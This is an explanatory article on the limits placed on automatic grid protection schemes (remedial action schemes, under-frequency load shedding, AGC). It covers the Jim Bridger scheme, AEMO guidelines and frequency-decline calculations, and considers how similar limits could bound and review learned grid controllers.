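# Limits on the authority of automatic grid schemes, and what they offer for learned controllers

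## Why grids act automatically, and the parts of a limited scheme

An electric grid connects power plants to customers through high-voltage lines. People in control rooms run it most of the time, with advice from software. Some faults develop faster than people can respond, so utilities let machines disconnect power plants, cut off customers or change a plant's output without anyone's approval at the time. These schemes have worked for decades within narrow limits that engineers write down in advance. Those limits are newly relevant because researchers now propose grid controllers that learn their behaviour through training instead of following written rules.

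### Balance, limits and time

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so plants must produce what customers use at every moment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's mandatory reliability standards. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares each of the four North American interconnections to a single large machine whose generators all turn in step. The speed of that machine is the frequency, normally 60 hertz (cycles per second). Frequency rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when supply runs short.

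A generator fails somewhere on a large grid every day. The spinning mass of the remaining generators gives up some of its stored energy, which slows the resulting fall in frequency. Governors, the speed controls on individual generators, then add power, while motors across the grid turn more slowly and draw less. NERC reproduces one trace from the western grid in which frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss of a large unit. These first responses stop the fall, and a slower layer of control then brings frequency back to 60 hertz over the next one to ten minutes.

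*August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 blackout, lists balance as one of seven concepts behind the reliability standards. Operators must also maintain voltage, which depends on a separate balance of reactive power (the part of the power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields in equipment and does no useful work). They must keep the flow on each line below its thermal limit, because an overloaded line heats up, sags and may touch a tree. Line loading is the flow divided by the limit, so a value above 1 means an overload. Operators must also keep the system stable, meaning that generators stay in step and voltages settle after a disturbance.

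Planners assume that equipment will break. A contingency is the loss of a line, generator or other element that the grid is planned to survive. Planners most fear a cascade, in which one loss overloads neighbouring equipment, that equipment disconnects too, and the failures spread.

The time available to respond depends on the problem. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees grid reliability in western North America, gives rough figures in its *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022). When generators are about to fall out of step, or voltage is about to collapse quickly, corrective action may be needed within a few cycles and usually within a second. One cycle lasts about 17 thousandths of a second. Slow voltage collapse may allow several seconds, and an overloaded line up to several minutes. Single cycles matter in the fastest cases, and a scheme gains one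 to five of them by responding to the signal that tells a circuit breaker to open, without waiting for the breaker to move.

Operators can deal with some overloads by hand, so the need for speed only partly explains why grids use automatic schemes. According to WECC, the schemes have spread mainly because they cost less than new lines and power plants and take less time to permit and build. A utility that installs one can often send more power over its existing lines than would otherwise be safe. The grid then relies on the scheme instead of spare capacity, which makes a failure of the scheme more serious.

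### Three families of automatic action

A remedial action scheme (RAS) detects particular events, such as the loss of a specified line, and responds with a planned action, such as tripping (abruptly disconnecting) a generator. Detection, decision and action often happen at different sites, linked by fast communications. Henneberg and Erwin counted 552 of these schemes in North America around 2016, 282 of them in the West, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*.

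Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) is cruder, and utilities reserve it for severe disturbances. Relays in many substations each measure the local frequency. When it falls to a set level, they disconnect a block of customers within seconds or fractions of a second, without needing a central computer. This is meant to rebalance supply and demand before the whole system goes down.

Automatic generation control (AGC) makes small adjustments all day. A central computer collects measurements every two to six seconds and calculates how far its own area is out of balance, a figure called area control error. In an example from NERC, an area has arranged to buy 300 megawatts (MW) but is drawing 310, so it is 10 MW short. Frequency is also 0.01 hertz high, and the area's share of correcting that is to generate 5 MW less. The net error is therefore 5 MW of under-generation. AGC signals selected plants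 to adjust their output to reduce the error.

Different documents govern the three. NERC defines a RAS as a scheme designed to "detect predetermined System conditions and automatically take corrective actions", which may include adjusting or tripping generation, tripping load (customers' demand) or reconfiguring the network. The definition has fourteen exclusions, including one for load shedding that uses only distributed relays and another for generator controls such as AGC. Henneberg and Erwin explain that without the exclusions, rules meant for custom-built schemes could have applied to common protection and control equipment. Whether a scheme counts as a RAS depends more on its architecture than on its effect. WECC considers load shedding ordered by a central controller to be typically a RAS, although it may cut power to the same customers as distributed relays would.

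Relay-only load shedding has its own standard, NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, which sets design and documentation requirements for "last resort system preservation measures". WECC (2026) balloted an update to the western variant of that standard in March and April. For AGC the nearest equivalent is NERC's *Balancing Authority Control*. An earlier version was titled "Automatic Generation Control", according to the New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Retired reliability standards*. The stated purpose of the newer version concerns how often the data behind the error signal arrives, how accurate it is and how reliably operators receive it. Other documents cover how far AGC may move a power plant.

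### Five questions to ask of any scheme

The same five questions reveal the limits on all three, even though their paperwork is separate. The questions correspond closely to what WECC expects the studies behind a RAS to settle, and to the checklist for reviewers in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the standard for RAS.

In a simple example from NERC, two lines connect a group of power plants to a centre of demand, and neither line can carry the plants' full output alone. A RAS monitors both lines and cuts generation when either is lost. The table lists the scheme's limits, with an arming threshold taken from another NERC example.

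| Question | Term for the answer | Two-line example |
|---|---|---|
| What may set the scheme off? | Trigger | Loss of either line |
| When is it switched on? | Arming | Only while the two lines together carry more than 500 MW |
| What may it do? | Action set | Trip or ramp down generation at these plants |
| How much, and how fast? | Authority limit | Down to a level the remaining line can carry, within the time the studies allow |
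| What happens when part of it breaks? | Failure state | The grid must stay within its performance limits despite any single faulty component |

Arming a scheme prepares it to act when a trigger occurs, and a disarmed scheme does not respond to triggers. In the example, losing a line on a quiet night overloads nothing, so the scheme stays disarmed and a false signal about the line does no harm. Some schemes have no separate arming step and are always ready to act.

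On the fourth question, WECC asks designers to find the minimum action that resolves each contingency and, where it matters, the maximum the grid can accept. A scheme that sheds customers, for example, has to disconnect enough of them to fix the problem without disconnecting so many that voltage rises above its limit.

A broken part may stop a scheme from acting or make it act for no reason. Engineers call the second failure inadvertent operation. For all but low-impact schemes, NERC requires that the grid remain stable, without cascading or overloads, if a single faulty component sets the scheme off by mistake. NERC notes that the worst false operation is often the one in which every programmed action happens at once. Because the set of actions is short and fixed, an engineer can test that case in a grid simulator, and much of people's confidence in automatic schemes depends on being able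 to do so. WECC's *Western Interconnection RAS Review* (2019) bases the level of review on the possible damage. A region-wide panel of specialists reviews a scheme if its failure or incorrect operation could cause the loss of 300 MW of firm load (demand the utility has committed to serve) or 1,000 MW of generation.

### Dependability and security

Protection engineers use "dependability" for the likelihood that a scheme acts when it should, and "security" for the likelihood that it does not act when it should not. Security in this sense is unrelated to cybersecurity.

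Raising either dependability or security tends to lower the other, because most schemes infer an event from imperfect measurements. A more sensitive setting catches more real events, but also more harmless ones that resemble them. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) describes how utilities alternate between favoring one and the other. After a relay fails to trip for a real fault, engineers make it more sensitive. Some years later, the relay trips for no good reason, and they come under pressure to undo the change. The paper covers relays that protect individual lines, but the same conflict applies to any scheme that acts on a threshold.

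Suppose, for illustration, that a detector misses one real event in a hundred and raises a false alarm on one quiet occasion in a hundred, and that separate detectors err independently. If either of two detectors can trigger the scheme, it misses only one event in 10,000 but acts falsely on about two quiet occasions in a hundred. If both must agree, it misses about two events in a hundred but acts falsely on only one quiet occasion in 10,000. If any two of three detectors must agree, misses and false actions both fall to about three in 10,000.

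The conflict can therefore be eased by adding equipment or delay. The third detector costs money, but NERC accepts voting arrangements of this kind as a defence against inadvertent operation. Pond and colleagues suggest delaying the most sensitive relay elements by five to seven cycles, which adds considerable security and slows the response only to the faintest faults. They argue that modern relays can deliver both qualities if engineers stop copying the settings of older electromechanical equipment. A scheme that must act within a few cycles has little room for such a delay.

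Designers can also make a RAS more dependable by arming more load than the contingency requires, so that the rest suffices if one site fails to disconnect. NERC permits this "over-tripping" as long as disconnecting the whole armed amount does no other harm. Over-tripping reduces security, because a false operation disconnects more customers than the real event would have required. As demand grows at the chosen sites, the same switches may also cut off more load than anyone studied, without anyone noticing. Partly for this reason, NERC requires a fresh evaluation of every scheme at least once every five years.

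### What a learned controller is

Like a RAS, a learned controller takes measurements from the grid and chooses an action, but its rule for choosing, called its policy, comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the policy repeatedly operates a simulated grid. After each step, the simulator returns a score, called the reward, which might fall when a line is overloaded or a customer loses power. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that choices that led to higher rewards become more likely. The policy is usually a neural network, a long calculation that may have thousands or millions of adjustable constants, called weights.

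A trained policy is appealing because it is flexible. It produces some response to any combination of measurements, including ones nobody thought to study, whereas engineers have to study each contingency before a conventional RAS can respond to it. This flexibility also makes the policy hard to review.

An engineer can point to the line of code or the relay contact that holds the trigger in the two-line scheme. This isn't possible in a neural network, because each weight contributes to many decisions and its effect on any of them depends on the other weights. The trigger exists only implicitly, as the set of all measurements for which the network produces something other than "do nothing". A hundred measurements with ten possible levels each give 10 to the power of 100 combinations, so testing can only sample them. The network also has no arming condition unless someone adds a switch outside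 it. If a dead sensor sends it a zero, the network will still calculate an action, and a reader cannot tell from the weights whether that action will be sensible.

Penalizing customer disconnections in the training reward does not forbid them either. The trained policy may still disconnect customers wherever the gain elsewhere in the score outweighs the penalty.

It is easier to determine what the controller may do. A network has a fixed set of outputs, and if none of them leads to a particular breaker, the controller cannot open that breaker. But a reviewer learns this from the wiring, without reading the network's weights. Mathematical tools can sometimes prove that a network's output stays within a bound over a given range of inputs, though someone must first choose the bound. So checkable answers mostly have to come from what engineers build around the network, such as a runtime filter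 that passes, alters or blocks each action the network outputs.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single type of evidence is enough to show whether such limits work and what their drawbacks are. Design documents record the authority that engineers meant a scheme to have, which may differ from what the installed equipment does. Reliability analysis estimates how often schemes fail and in which direction, but its results depend heavily on assumed failure rates and on whether parts actually fail independently. Event reports describe how real grids behaved under stress, but investigators mostly write them after something large has gone wrong, so the reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

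Evidence about learned controllers is newer and comes mainly from models. A proof in control theory can show that a controller will never cross a limit, provided the real grid behaves like the equations in the proof. In simulation, a researcher can run the same controller with and without a limit and measure the difference, but the result doesn't account for anything the simulator leaves out. Review practice offers evidence on whether an outsider can check the limits with the documents and time available. For a new RAS in North America, NERC gives the reviewer four months.

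## Design documents on remedial action schemes: triggers, arming and fixed actions

Planners first simulate the loss of each important line or generator under many conditions to find cases in which the grid would not meet its performance rules. If they choose a remedial action scheme (RAS) as the remedy, they run further studies to determine what will trigger it and what it will do. WECC's design guide offers advice on each step, but the binding requirements are in NERC's standard. The scheme at the Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming follows the same steps on a much larger scale.

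### How a scheme detects trouble

WECC sorts schemes by what they detect. An event-based scheme detects an outage or fault directly, for example through electrical contacts that move with a circuit breaker. A parameter-based scheme infers the event from a sudden change in a measurement such as power flow or voltage angle. Designers mostly use this method to detect a breaker opening at the far end of a line. A response-based scheme monitors how the grid behaves during the disturbance and adjusts its action accordingly.

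Event-based and parameter-based schemes are open-loop. They take an action that engineers planned in advance and do not adjust it based on measured results. Response-based schemes are closed-loop. They measure the effect of each action before deciding whether to do more. If losing one line would overload its neighbour, an open-loop scheme might trip 600 MW of generation as soon as the first line is lost. A closed-loop scheme might lower generation by 100 MW, check the loading on the remaining line, and repeat until the loading falls below the line's rating.

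Closed-loop action can match the size of the disturbance more closely, but WECC warns that it is usually too slow to prevent instability after a severe disturbance. WECC recommends it where a gradual, step-by-step response is acceptable. Most of the faster schemes combine a detected event with one or more measurements.

Open-loop schemes are also easier to check, because an engineer can list each event with its planned action and simulate every pair. The total action of a closed-loop scheme depends on how the grid responds to earlier steps, so the engineer must also limit the size and number of steps. A learned controller that repeatedly reads measurements and chooses a new action is closed-loop, so a reviewer would need the same limits to check it.

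Even a simple event, such as a line opening, can be hard to detect reliably. During maintenance, technicians may isolate a breaker with separate switches and then close it for testing. Its contacts then indicate a closed breaker, although no current can reach the line through it. Low current is another sign that a line is open, but a line connected at only one end still draws a little current. A low-current threshold has to be above that level and below the smallest current the line carries in normal service. On a short line, or one whose flow can reverse, the gap between the two may be very small.

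For these reasons WECC tells designers to emphasize security when they choose detectors. It suggests that a scheme act on a breaker's contacts only if low current or low power confirms that the line is open. This prevents a false action when someone leaves a maintenance switch in the wrong position. WECC advises "extreme caution" with triggers based on how fast a measurement changes, because local faults and routine switching also cause fast changes. Noise or a lost signal on the communication channels must not set the scheme off either.

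### What the studies must fix

The studies must determine the arming criteria, the triggers (which WECC calls initiating conditions), the minimum and maximum action, how long the action may take, and what harm it could do elsewhere on the grid.

Take a two-line scheme like the one in the previous section, but with each line rated at 1,000 MW and a combined flow of 1,500 MW. If one line fails, the other is overloaded by 500 MW. The scheme can remove the overload by tripping two generating units that produce 300 MW each, and it needs to be armed only above 1,000 MW. The arming table might look like this:

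| Combined flow before the loss | Overload if one line fails | Armed action | Flow on the surviving line afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 MW | None | None (disarmed) | Up to 1,000 MW |
| Over 1,000 and up to 1,300 MW | Up to 300 MW | Trip one unit | 700 to 1,000 MW |
| Over 1,300 and up to 1,600 MW | 300 to 600 MW | Trip both units | 700 to 1,000 MW |
| Over 1,600 MW | Over 600 MW | None sufficient; operators must keep the flow below this level | Not applicable |

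At 1,500 MW, losing a line would raise the line loading to 1.5, and tripping both units would bring it down to 0.9. A simpler scheme could omit the second row and trip both units whenever the flow exceeded 1,000 MW, but it would sometimes disconnect 600 MW to relieve an overload of 10 MW. The table also assumes both units are running at full output. Tripping a unit that is producing only 200 MW removes only 200 MW, so a practical scheme has to measure the units as well as the lines.

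Planners find the minimum action by locating the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance in their simulations. At 1,500 MW the minimum is 500 MW, and the smallest available combination that reaches it is 600 MW. WECC recommends adding enough margin that the scheme still delivers the minimum after its worst credible internal failure. If one unit's breaker stuck, for instance, only 300 MW would come off and the surviving line would still be overloaded by 200 MW. The designer could cover this by over-tripping, in this case by arming a third unit.

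The time allowed affects that choice. Operators may be able to remove the last 200 MW by hand if the only problem is an overload, but if generators are about to fall out of step, the scheme has to include the margin from the start.

The maximum action depends on what other problems it could cause. Tripping generation to protect one line leaves the whole interconnection short of power, and frequency falls. If frequency fell far enough, load shedding relays would disconnect customers across the western grid. Engineers can miss this effect because it appears five to ten seconds after the event, and studies of generator stability normally cover a shorter period.

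WECC therefore caps the generation a scheme may drop. The amount should never exceed the western grid's Resource Loss Protection Criteria, the sudden loss of generation that the grid must be able to withstand, unless the scheme also sheds firm load to match the excess. If the limit were 2,500 MW, for example, a scheme that dropped 2,700 MW would also have to shed 200 MW of firm load. The cap applies whatever the local problem, so even if a line needed more relief, the scheme could not provide it by dropping generation alone.

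### Arming by computer or by hand

In many schemes, a computer in the control centre or a processor in a substation compares the actual line flows with the table's thresholds and arms the scheme automatically. WECC asks that the dispatcher, who operates the grid from the control room, at least be able to see whether the scheme is armed.

In other schemes, the dispatcher does the arming, following written procedures or a computer's recommendations on when to do so. A display shows the current status. If the recommendations come from the control centre computer, WECC suggests keeping a lookup table as a backup. In the two-line example, if the computer failed, the dispatcher could read the combined flow from a meter, find the row for 1,500 MW, and arm both units.

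Dispatchers can also influence which action the scheme will take. For example, where either of two substations could shed the required load, the scheme initially selects one and the dispatcher may override that selection. The dispatcher might know that one of the substations currently supplies a hospital running without its backup generator. Because the dispatcher makes the choice before an emergency, this use of human judgement doesn't delay the response.

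Schemes that are always armed monitor for a sudden critical change, whatever the flow was before. Because they are never disarmed, they rely entirely on their detectors to avoid inadvertent operation.

Most of the safety benefit of arming comes from the hours when the scheme is disarmed, and automatic arming provides that benefit too. A dispatcher who arms the scheme manually can account for things it does not measure, such as a crew working on the wiring that carries the trigger signal. But the dispatcher has to notice each time the flow crosses a threshold, which is most likely under heavy load, when the control room has other work. Arming late could leave the scheme unready when a line fails, and forgetting to disarm it could let a false signal trip generators for no benefit.

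WECC accepts both manual and automatic arming and leaves the choice to each utility. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *Draft Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022), written for the grid of eastern and southern Australia, favour automatic arming. Under them, operators should generally not have to arm and disarm schemes by hand as conditions change, although a notable change in the network's layout may justify it. The guidelines also allow manual arming where it is needed to prevent a scheme from operating wrongly when it is not needed. Both positions rest on engineering judgement, not measured rates of human error.

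Automatic arming with a manual off switch keeps much of the benefit of both automatic and manual arming. WECC distinguishes between a scheme that is in service and one that is armed. Dispatchers can take an automatically armed scheme out of service when they have reason to distrust it, and otherwise let the computer apply the arming thresholds. The same arrangement would suit a learned controller, with a switch outside the neural network that armed it only when the combined flow exceeded 1,000 MW.

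### Why the control centre computer needs at least four seconds

Utilities sometimes run the whole scheme on the control centre's energy management system, the computer that already collects measurements and sends commands. It typically polls the substations every two to four seconds. A new measurement may take one scan to reach the computer, and the resulting command may take another to reach the equipment. WECC therefore assumes the round trip takes at least four seconds, or twice the scan time. A safer estimate is three to five times the scan time, or 6 to 20 seconds.

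These delays make the computer too slow to keep generators in step. It may suit overloads and slow voltage problems that can wait at least six to ten seconds, including the overload in the two-line example. A learned controller using the same measurements and command links would have the same delay, however fast its own calculation was.

A wide disturbance also floods the computer with alarms and operator commands just when the scheme may have to act. In the August 2003 blackout, data in one control centre stopped updating. WECC cites this as a reason a utility may need a second scheme that does not depend on the control centre.

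Ordinary maintenance can also interfere with a RAS. Disconnecting a wire from a breaker's status input usually affects only the control room display, but it may trip a power plant if a RAS uses the same input as its trigger. Routine changes to the computer's database can also arm, trigger or disable a scheme by mistake. Separate equipment costs more, but it keeps this work away from the scheme.

### The Jim Bridger scheme

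The Jim Bridger plant has four coal-fired units of 530 MW each. PacifiCorp operates the plant and co-owns it with Idaho Power. Most of its output travels west on three long 345-kilovolt lines, and since the early 1970s the plant has needed a remedial action scheme (RAS) to use their full capacity. *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, 2009) describes the third generation of the scheme. PacifiCorp and the equipment supplier wrote the paper during final commissioning, so it is better evidence of the scheme's design than of its later performance.

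The lines cross rugged country at up to 8,300 feet and average about 0.8 faults a week. A fault near the plant pulls down the local voltage, which keeps the generators from sending out their power. The turbines continue to drive the generators, so they speed up. Once relays have disconnected the faulty line, the generators must settle back into step with the grid over the remaining lines, which they cannot do if the plant was producing too much power. The scheme prevents this by tripping one or more units, which reduces the power the remaining lines must carry.

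**Timing.** In the most severe cases, a generator must be disconnected within five cycles, or about 83 milliseconds, of the start of the fault. For faults close to the plant, the line relays take 16 milliseconds and the generator's breaker takes 25. The designers gave the RAS 20 milliseconds between these steps, which brings the total to 61 milliseconds. In tests, the controllers took less than 17 milliseconds.

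The scheme waits longer after a fault on a single wire, which is less severe but can spread to the other wires. If it acted at once, it might trip one small unit and then have to trip another when the fault spread. With a short delay, the controllers can determine how severe the fault will be and trip as little generation as possible.

The controllers monitor eleven transmission lines for sudden loss. For six of these lines, losing just one never trips a unit, however much the plant is producing, but losing several lines at nearly the same time may. For lines that start at the plant, relays also classify the fault by severity and distance. The controllers can take only seven actions: trip any of the four units, bypass one group of capacitors on a line, or send a switching signal to either of two other groups.

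**Arming levels.** In the two-line example, the arming threshold is fixed at 1,000 MW. The Jim Bridger controllers keep up to 64 arming levels for different contingencies and recalculate them every 200 milliseconds. Each level is the amount of power above which a particular contingency would require the scheme to trip a unit.

Shah, Hines and colleagues give the equation for the arming levels in *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation*. It starts with a base number and adds a weighted term for each of several measured power flows, plus a term for series capacitors, which make a long line behave electrically like a shorter one. Bypassing some of these capacitors makes the generators less stable and lowers the arming levels.

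The weights, which the engineers call gain or scaling factors, come from planning studies. The controllers look them up by fault type, season and the equipment already out of service. Miller and colleagues report eight main tables of 256,000 entries each, which they manage with a separate database.

**The amount to trip.** For each contingency, the controllers then calculate how much generation they would have to shed:

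*G = F − A − X*

*F* is the plant's output or the flow leaving it, *A* is the arming level, and *X* is the generation the scheme has tripped in the past five seconds. The controllers also apply a correction factor from a table for some combinations of fault and outage, but it usually equals 1.

Suppose the plant is producing 2,000 MW from four equal units and the arming level for the loss of a certain line is 1,600 MW. Output exceeds that level by 400 MW, so the scheme trips one 500 MW unit. Two seconds later another line fails, with an arming level of 1,200 MW. The measurements are still swinging after the first event, so the controllers keep using the earlier flow of 2,000 MW. Without *X*, they would calculate 800 MW and trip two more units. Subtracting the 500 MW already tripped leaves 300 MW, so one more unit is enough.

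The controllers do this arithmetic for a first contingency before it happens and store the results in a matrix that lists each contingency beside the units to be tripped. When a line fails, they only have to find the right entry and send the signal, which is how they meet the 20-millisecond limit. Operators can also view the matrix on a screen to see what the scheme would do next.

The design is relevant to learned controllers because engineers can check the scheme's behaviour even though it has hundreds of thousands of weights, too many for anyone to judge by reading them one at a time. Each weight has a known place in an equation, the action set is short, and the planned response to every listed contingency is visible before the event. The weights in a neural network have no such known places, but engineers could require the network to fill in a similar matrix of responses ahead of time.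 A separate program could then check the entries before any of them took effect. This would work only for listed contingencies, so the network would lose its ability to respond to unforeseen events.

Operators may select which units the scheme will trip; otherwise the controllers select them. The controllers may trip no more than two units in one pass through their logic. This prevents a burst of signals from tripping the whole plant at once, but it does not by itself cap the total if more contingencies follow. A neighbouring Idaho Power scheme can also send requests to trip units, but for no more than two units in any 30 minutes.

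An unnecessary trip of a 530 MW coal unit is expensive and wears the unit, while a missed trip could cause a blackout. PacifiCorp therefore bought two complete systems, either of which can trip the units by itself. Each system has three controllers, and at least two must agree before it can act.

The two systems' instruments differ slightly, so when a measurement is close to a threshold, the systems may select different units. Both units would then trip when only one was needed. In tests the systems disagreed quite often. Miller and colleagues added a supervisor that compares the two matrices in advance and, if the matrices differ, blocks the system with more equipment problems. The comparison takes about 12 milliseconds, so after a first trip the controllers hold any new event for 16 milliseconds to let the supervisor finish.

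**Loss of the scheme.** If both systems are lost for any reason, PacifiCorp must cut the plant's output to 1,300 MW, about three-fifths of its maximum. The failure state therefore covers the grid as well as the equipment, so operators stop relying on a scheme that can no longer act. Anyone can check compliance by reading the plant's meter. The rule also gives PacifiCorp a strong commercial reason to keep the scheme working.

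A learned controller could operate under the same kind of rule if planners first worked out how much power the grid could carry safely without the controller. The rule would be hard to apply to a controller that made many small improvements across the network, because no single flow would be a measure of how much the grid depended on it.

### How the scheme grew

Each generation of the Jim Bridger scheme has been more complicated than the one before. According to Miller and colleagues, PacifiCorp accepted the added complexity so that the scheme would trip fewer units. A scheme has to be designed for the worst case of any condition it does not monitor. If the controllers did not monitor whether a certain capacitor was in service, for example, they would have to operate as if it were out. The older schemes monitored less and therefore tripped units that could safely have stayed on.

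About ten years after the third generation entered service, new wind farms in eastern Wyoming began to share the route west, whose limit stayed at 2,400 MW. PacifiCorp added three of them to the action set. The wind farms are farther away, so tripping them gives less relief per megawatt. In one simulation, Shah and colleagues found that tripping 627 MW of wind had nearly the same effect on voltage as tripping 497 MW at the coal plant. They settled on a ratio of 1.3 MW of wind to 1 MW of coal, which operators can adjust. They also found that the coal units still had to trip within five cycles, while the wind farms could take up to eight.

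The engineers capped the wind generation that the scheme may trip at 627 MW, out of a possible 877 MW. However, if no permitted combination is large enough, the last published step for choosing units is to select the two largest suitable coal units and a wind combination "greater than" the cap. This may be a deliberate exception or a mistake in the text. A reviewer would have to find out which, because it determines whether the scheme may trip more than 627 MW of wind.

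Shah and colleagues tested the new logic by connecting real controllers to a simulator and running 130 cases, for each of which planners had already written down the correct action. The tests uncovered some situations in which the scheme's response needed to change. A learned controller could be tested similarly, but 130 cases would provide less evidence about its behavior. The engineers at Jim Bridger could choose cases to exercise each branch of the logic they had written, and a neural network has no comparable list of branches.

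### Australia's preference for simpler schemes

Australia's market operator, AEMO, has tried to limit this kind of growth. Its *Publication of Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022) records that consultation on the guidelines has concluded. The July 2022 draft includes numerical limits that WECC's guide lacks, though they are guidance and engineers may depart from them with good reason.

The net generation lost, including any that the scheme trips, should not exceed 100 MW for a single contingency that planners treat as reasonably likely, unless AEMO and the network company agree on another reasonable figure. A scheme that serves one power plant or large customer should have no more than four local contingencies as triggers and, unless it is a wide-area scheme, should monitor no more than four pieces of equipment or measurements. AEMO advises against monitoring distant parts of the grid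 for such a scheme, because this can make the system much harder to operate.

The draft also favors runback over tripping. Runback lowers a generator's output but leaves it connected, so the generator continues to support voltage and can raise its output again once the problem has passed. But runback usually takes a few seconds to tens of seconds, which would be far too slow for the faults that threaten Jim Bridger.

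AEMO asks designers to rate the consequences if a scheme fails to act, acts wrongly or interferes with another scheme. For each case, they rate damage to equipment, loss of supply and breaches of the rules, and the worst of the nine ratings applies to the whole scheme. In one worked example, a scheme lowers the output of a 200 MW generator to protect a line. Acting wrongly would do no material harm, but failing to act could overload the line, so the overall rating is moderate. In another, a scheme trips up to 600 MW of generation and 600 MW of load to keep two regions connected. If it failed to act, one region could lose more than half its demand, so the rating is catastrophic. Schemes rated in the two most serious of the five categories need duplicate equipment and separate communication routes.

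Interference between schemes is a growing concern because their number is rising. AEMO's *2024 GPSRR* (2024), a review of risks to the Australian grid, lists their proliferation among developments that pose challenges. Two schemes that are each safe alone may together trip more generation than either designer intended. The draft therefore recommends that designers minimize the combined effect of new and existing schemes, and that a piece of equipment should not normally belong to several schemes.

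Jim Bridger's scheme monitors eleven lines, some of them hundreds of kilometres away, which would far exceed the guideline of four for a scheme that serves one plant. Monitoring only four would make the scheme easier to review and operate. However, the controllers would then have to be set for worst-case conditions on everything they no longer monitored, and PacifiCorp's experience with its older schemes suggests that they would trip more units as a result.

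## Design documents on load shedding relays: frequency steps, delays and blocking

Unlike the Jim Bridger controllers, which depend on fast links to distant lines, an under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) relay measures frequency using only the voltage at its own substation. Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, so the loss of a power plant hundreds of kilometres away soon lowers it at the relay. The relay can therefore respond even if every communication link has failed.

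### How a relay decides

The relay measures frequency by timing the cycles of the alternating voltage. Engineers give it a frequency setting, a time delay and a block of load, usually one or more feeders (the lines that carry power from a substation to customers). A relay set to 59.5 Hz starts a timer when frequency falls below that level. If frequency recovers before the delay ends, the timer resets. Otherwise the relay signals the feeders' breakers to open, which takes a few more cycles.

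The delay helps keep the relay from shedding load because of a false reading. Short circuits and routine switching distort the voltage wave for a few cycles, and the relay may calculate a frequency that is too low. A longer delay filters out more of these errors, but frequency continues to fall while the timer runs.

Many relays also have low-voltage blocking, which prevents a trip while the voltage is below a set fraction of normal. If a fault cuts the only line into a substation, large motors on its feeders keep spinning briefly and act as generators, producing a weak voltage whose frequency drops as they slow. Without blocking, the relay might open the feeders even though the wider grid has no shortage, and customers would stay disconnected after the line returned. But if engineers set the blocking level too high, the relay could fail to trip in a real emergency that lowers both voltage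 and frequency.

Under-voltage load shedding uses similar relays to prevent voltage collapse. Voltage varies from place to place, so these relays disconnect customers only where it is low, which is also where shedding helps most. Their delays are often several seconds, because a fault or a large motor starting can briefly lower the voltage without danger of collapse. Voltage is a less reliable warning than frequency, because voltage-support equipment can keep it near normal until the grid is close to collapse.

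### How fast frequency falls

Immediately after a loss of generation, before governors respond, the rate at which frequency changes is approximately:

*df/dt = −(deficit × f₀) / (2 × H × S)*

Here *df/dt* is the rate of change of frequency in hertz per second, the deficit is the missing power in megawatts, and *f₀* is the nominal frequency. *S* is the combined rating of the running generators, treated here as megawatts. *H*, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full rated output. The minus sign means a deficit makes frequency fall. The 2 appears because stored energy depends on the square of speed, so slowing the machines by 1% releases about 2% of their stored energy.

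On a 60 Hz grid with *H* = 4 seconds, a deficit of 10% of the rating makes frequency fall at 0.75 Hz per second, reaching 59.5 Hz in 0.67 seconds. A 30% deficit triples the rate to 2.25 Hz per second, so a delay of 0.2 seconds lets frequency fall by a further 0.45 Hz.

Halving *H* doubles the rate at which frequency falls. Solar panels and most batteries connect through electronic inverters and add no spinning mass, so *H* tends to decrease as they replace conventional plants. A fast fall in frequency can also disconnect more generation. AEMO's *Separation leading to under-frequency in South Australia* (2023) assumed that one large gas plant would trip if frequency changed by more than 2 Hz per second, on average, for at least a tenth of a second. On Australia's 50 Hz grid, the formula gives 2 Hz per second for a 32% deficit when *H* is 4 seconds, and for a 16% deficit when *H* is 2 seconds.

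Some relays trigger on the rate of change of frequency, so they can detect a severe shortage before frequency reaches the first fixed setting and disconnect load sooner. In simulations for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Improving Load Shedding Schemes for Critical System Conditions*, disconnecting selected customers this way above 49 Hz reduced the frequency deviation in the most severe events and avoided excessive shedding in smaller ones.

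The rate of change of frequency is harder to measure than frequency itself. An error of 0.01 Hz in the difference between two readings a tenth of a second apart makes the calculated rate wrong by 0.1 Hz per second. The rate is also ambiguous, because 2.25 Hz per second could mean a 30% deficit with an inertia constant *H* of 4 seconds or a 15% deficit with *H* at 2 seconds. A relay that converts the rate into an amount of load to shed therefore depends on an assumption about which generators are running.

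### Why relays shed load in stages

Utilities divide the load into blocks with different frequency settings, so that larger shortages disconnect more customers. Suppose four blocks, each containing 8% of demand, have relays set to 59.5, 59.2, 58.9 and 58.6 Hz, and each block disconnects 0.2 seconds after frequency falls to its setting. The table compares this programme with a single block of 32% at 59.5 Hz on the same 60 Hz grid. It assumes that demand equals the generators' rating and leaves out the governors' response.

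| Programme | Initial deficit | Load shed | Frequency at the last disconnection | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks | 10% | 8% | 59.35 Hz | 2% short |
| Four blocks | 30% | 32% | 58.51 Hz | 2% surplus |
| Single block | 10% | 32% | 59.35 Hz | 22% surplus |
| Single block | 30% | 32% | 59.05 Hz | 2% surplus |

In the smaller event, the four-block programme leaves a 2% deficit. Frequency falls at only 0.15 Hz per second, so the governors have a second to make up the deficit before the frequency reaches the next setting. The single block sheds three times too much load. Frequency climbs back past 60 Hz within about 0.4 seconds, and generators may trip because they are turning too fast, which would cause another shortage.

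The single block performs better in the larger event because it disconnects all its load at once and stops the fall at 59.05 Hz. Staging lets frequency fall another 0.5 Hz. Designers accept this deeper drop in exchange for shedding far less load in smaller events, but they must keep the lowest frequency above the level at which generators disconnect to avoid damage.

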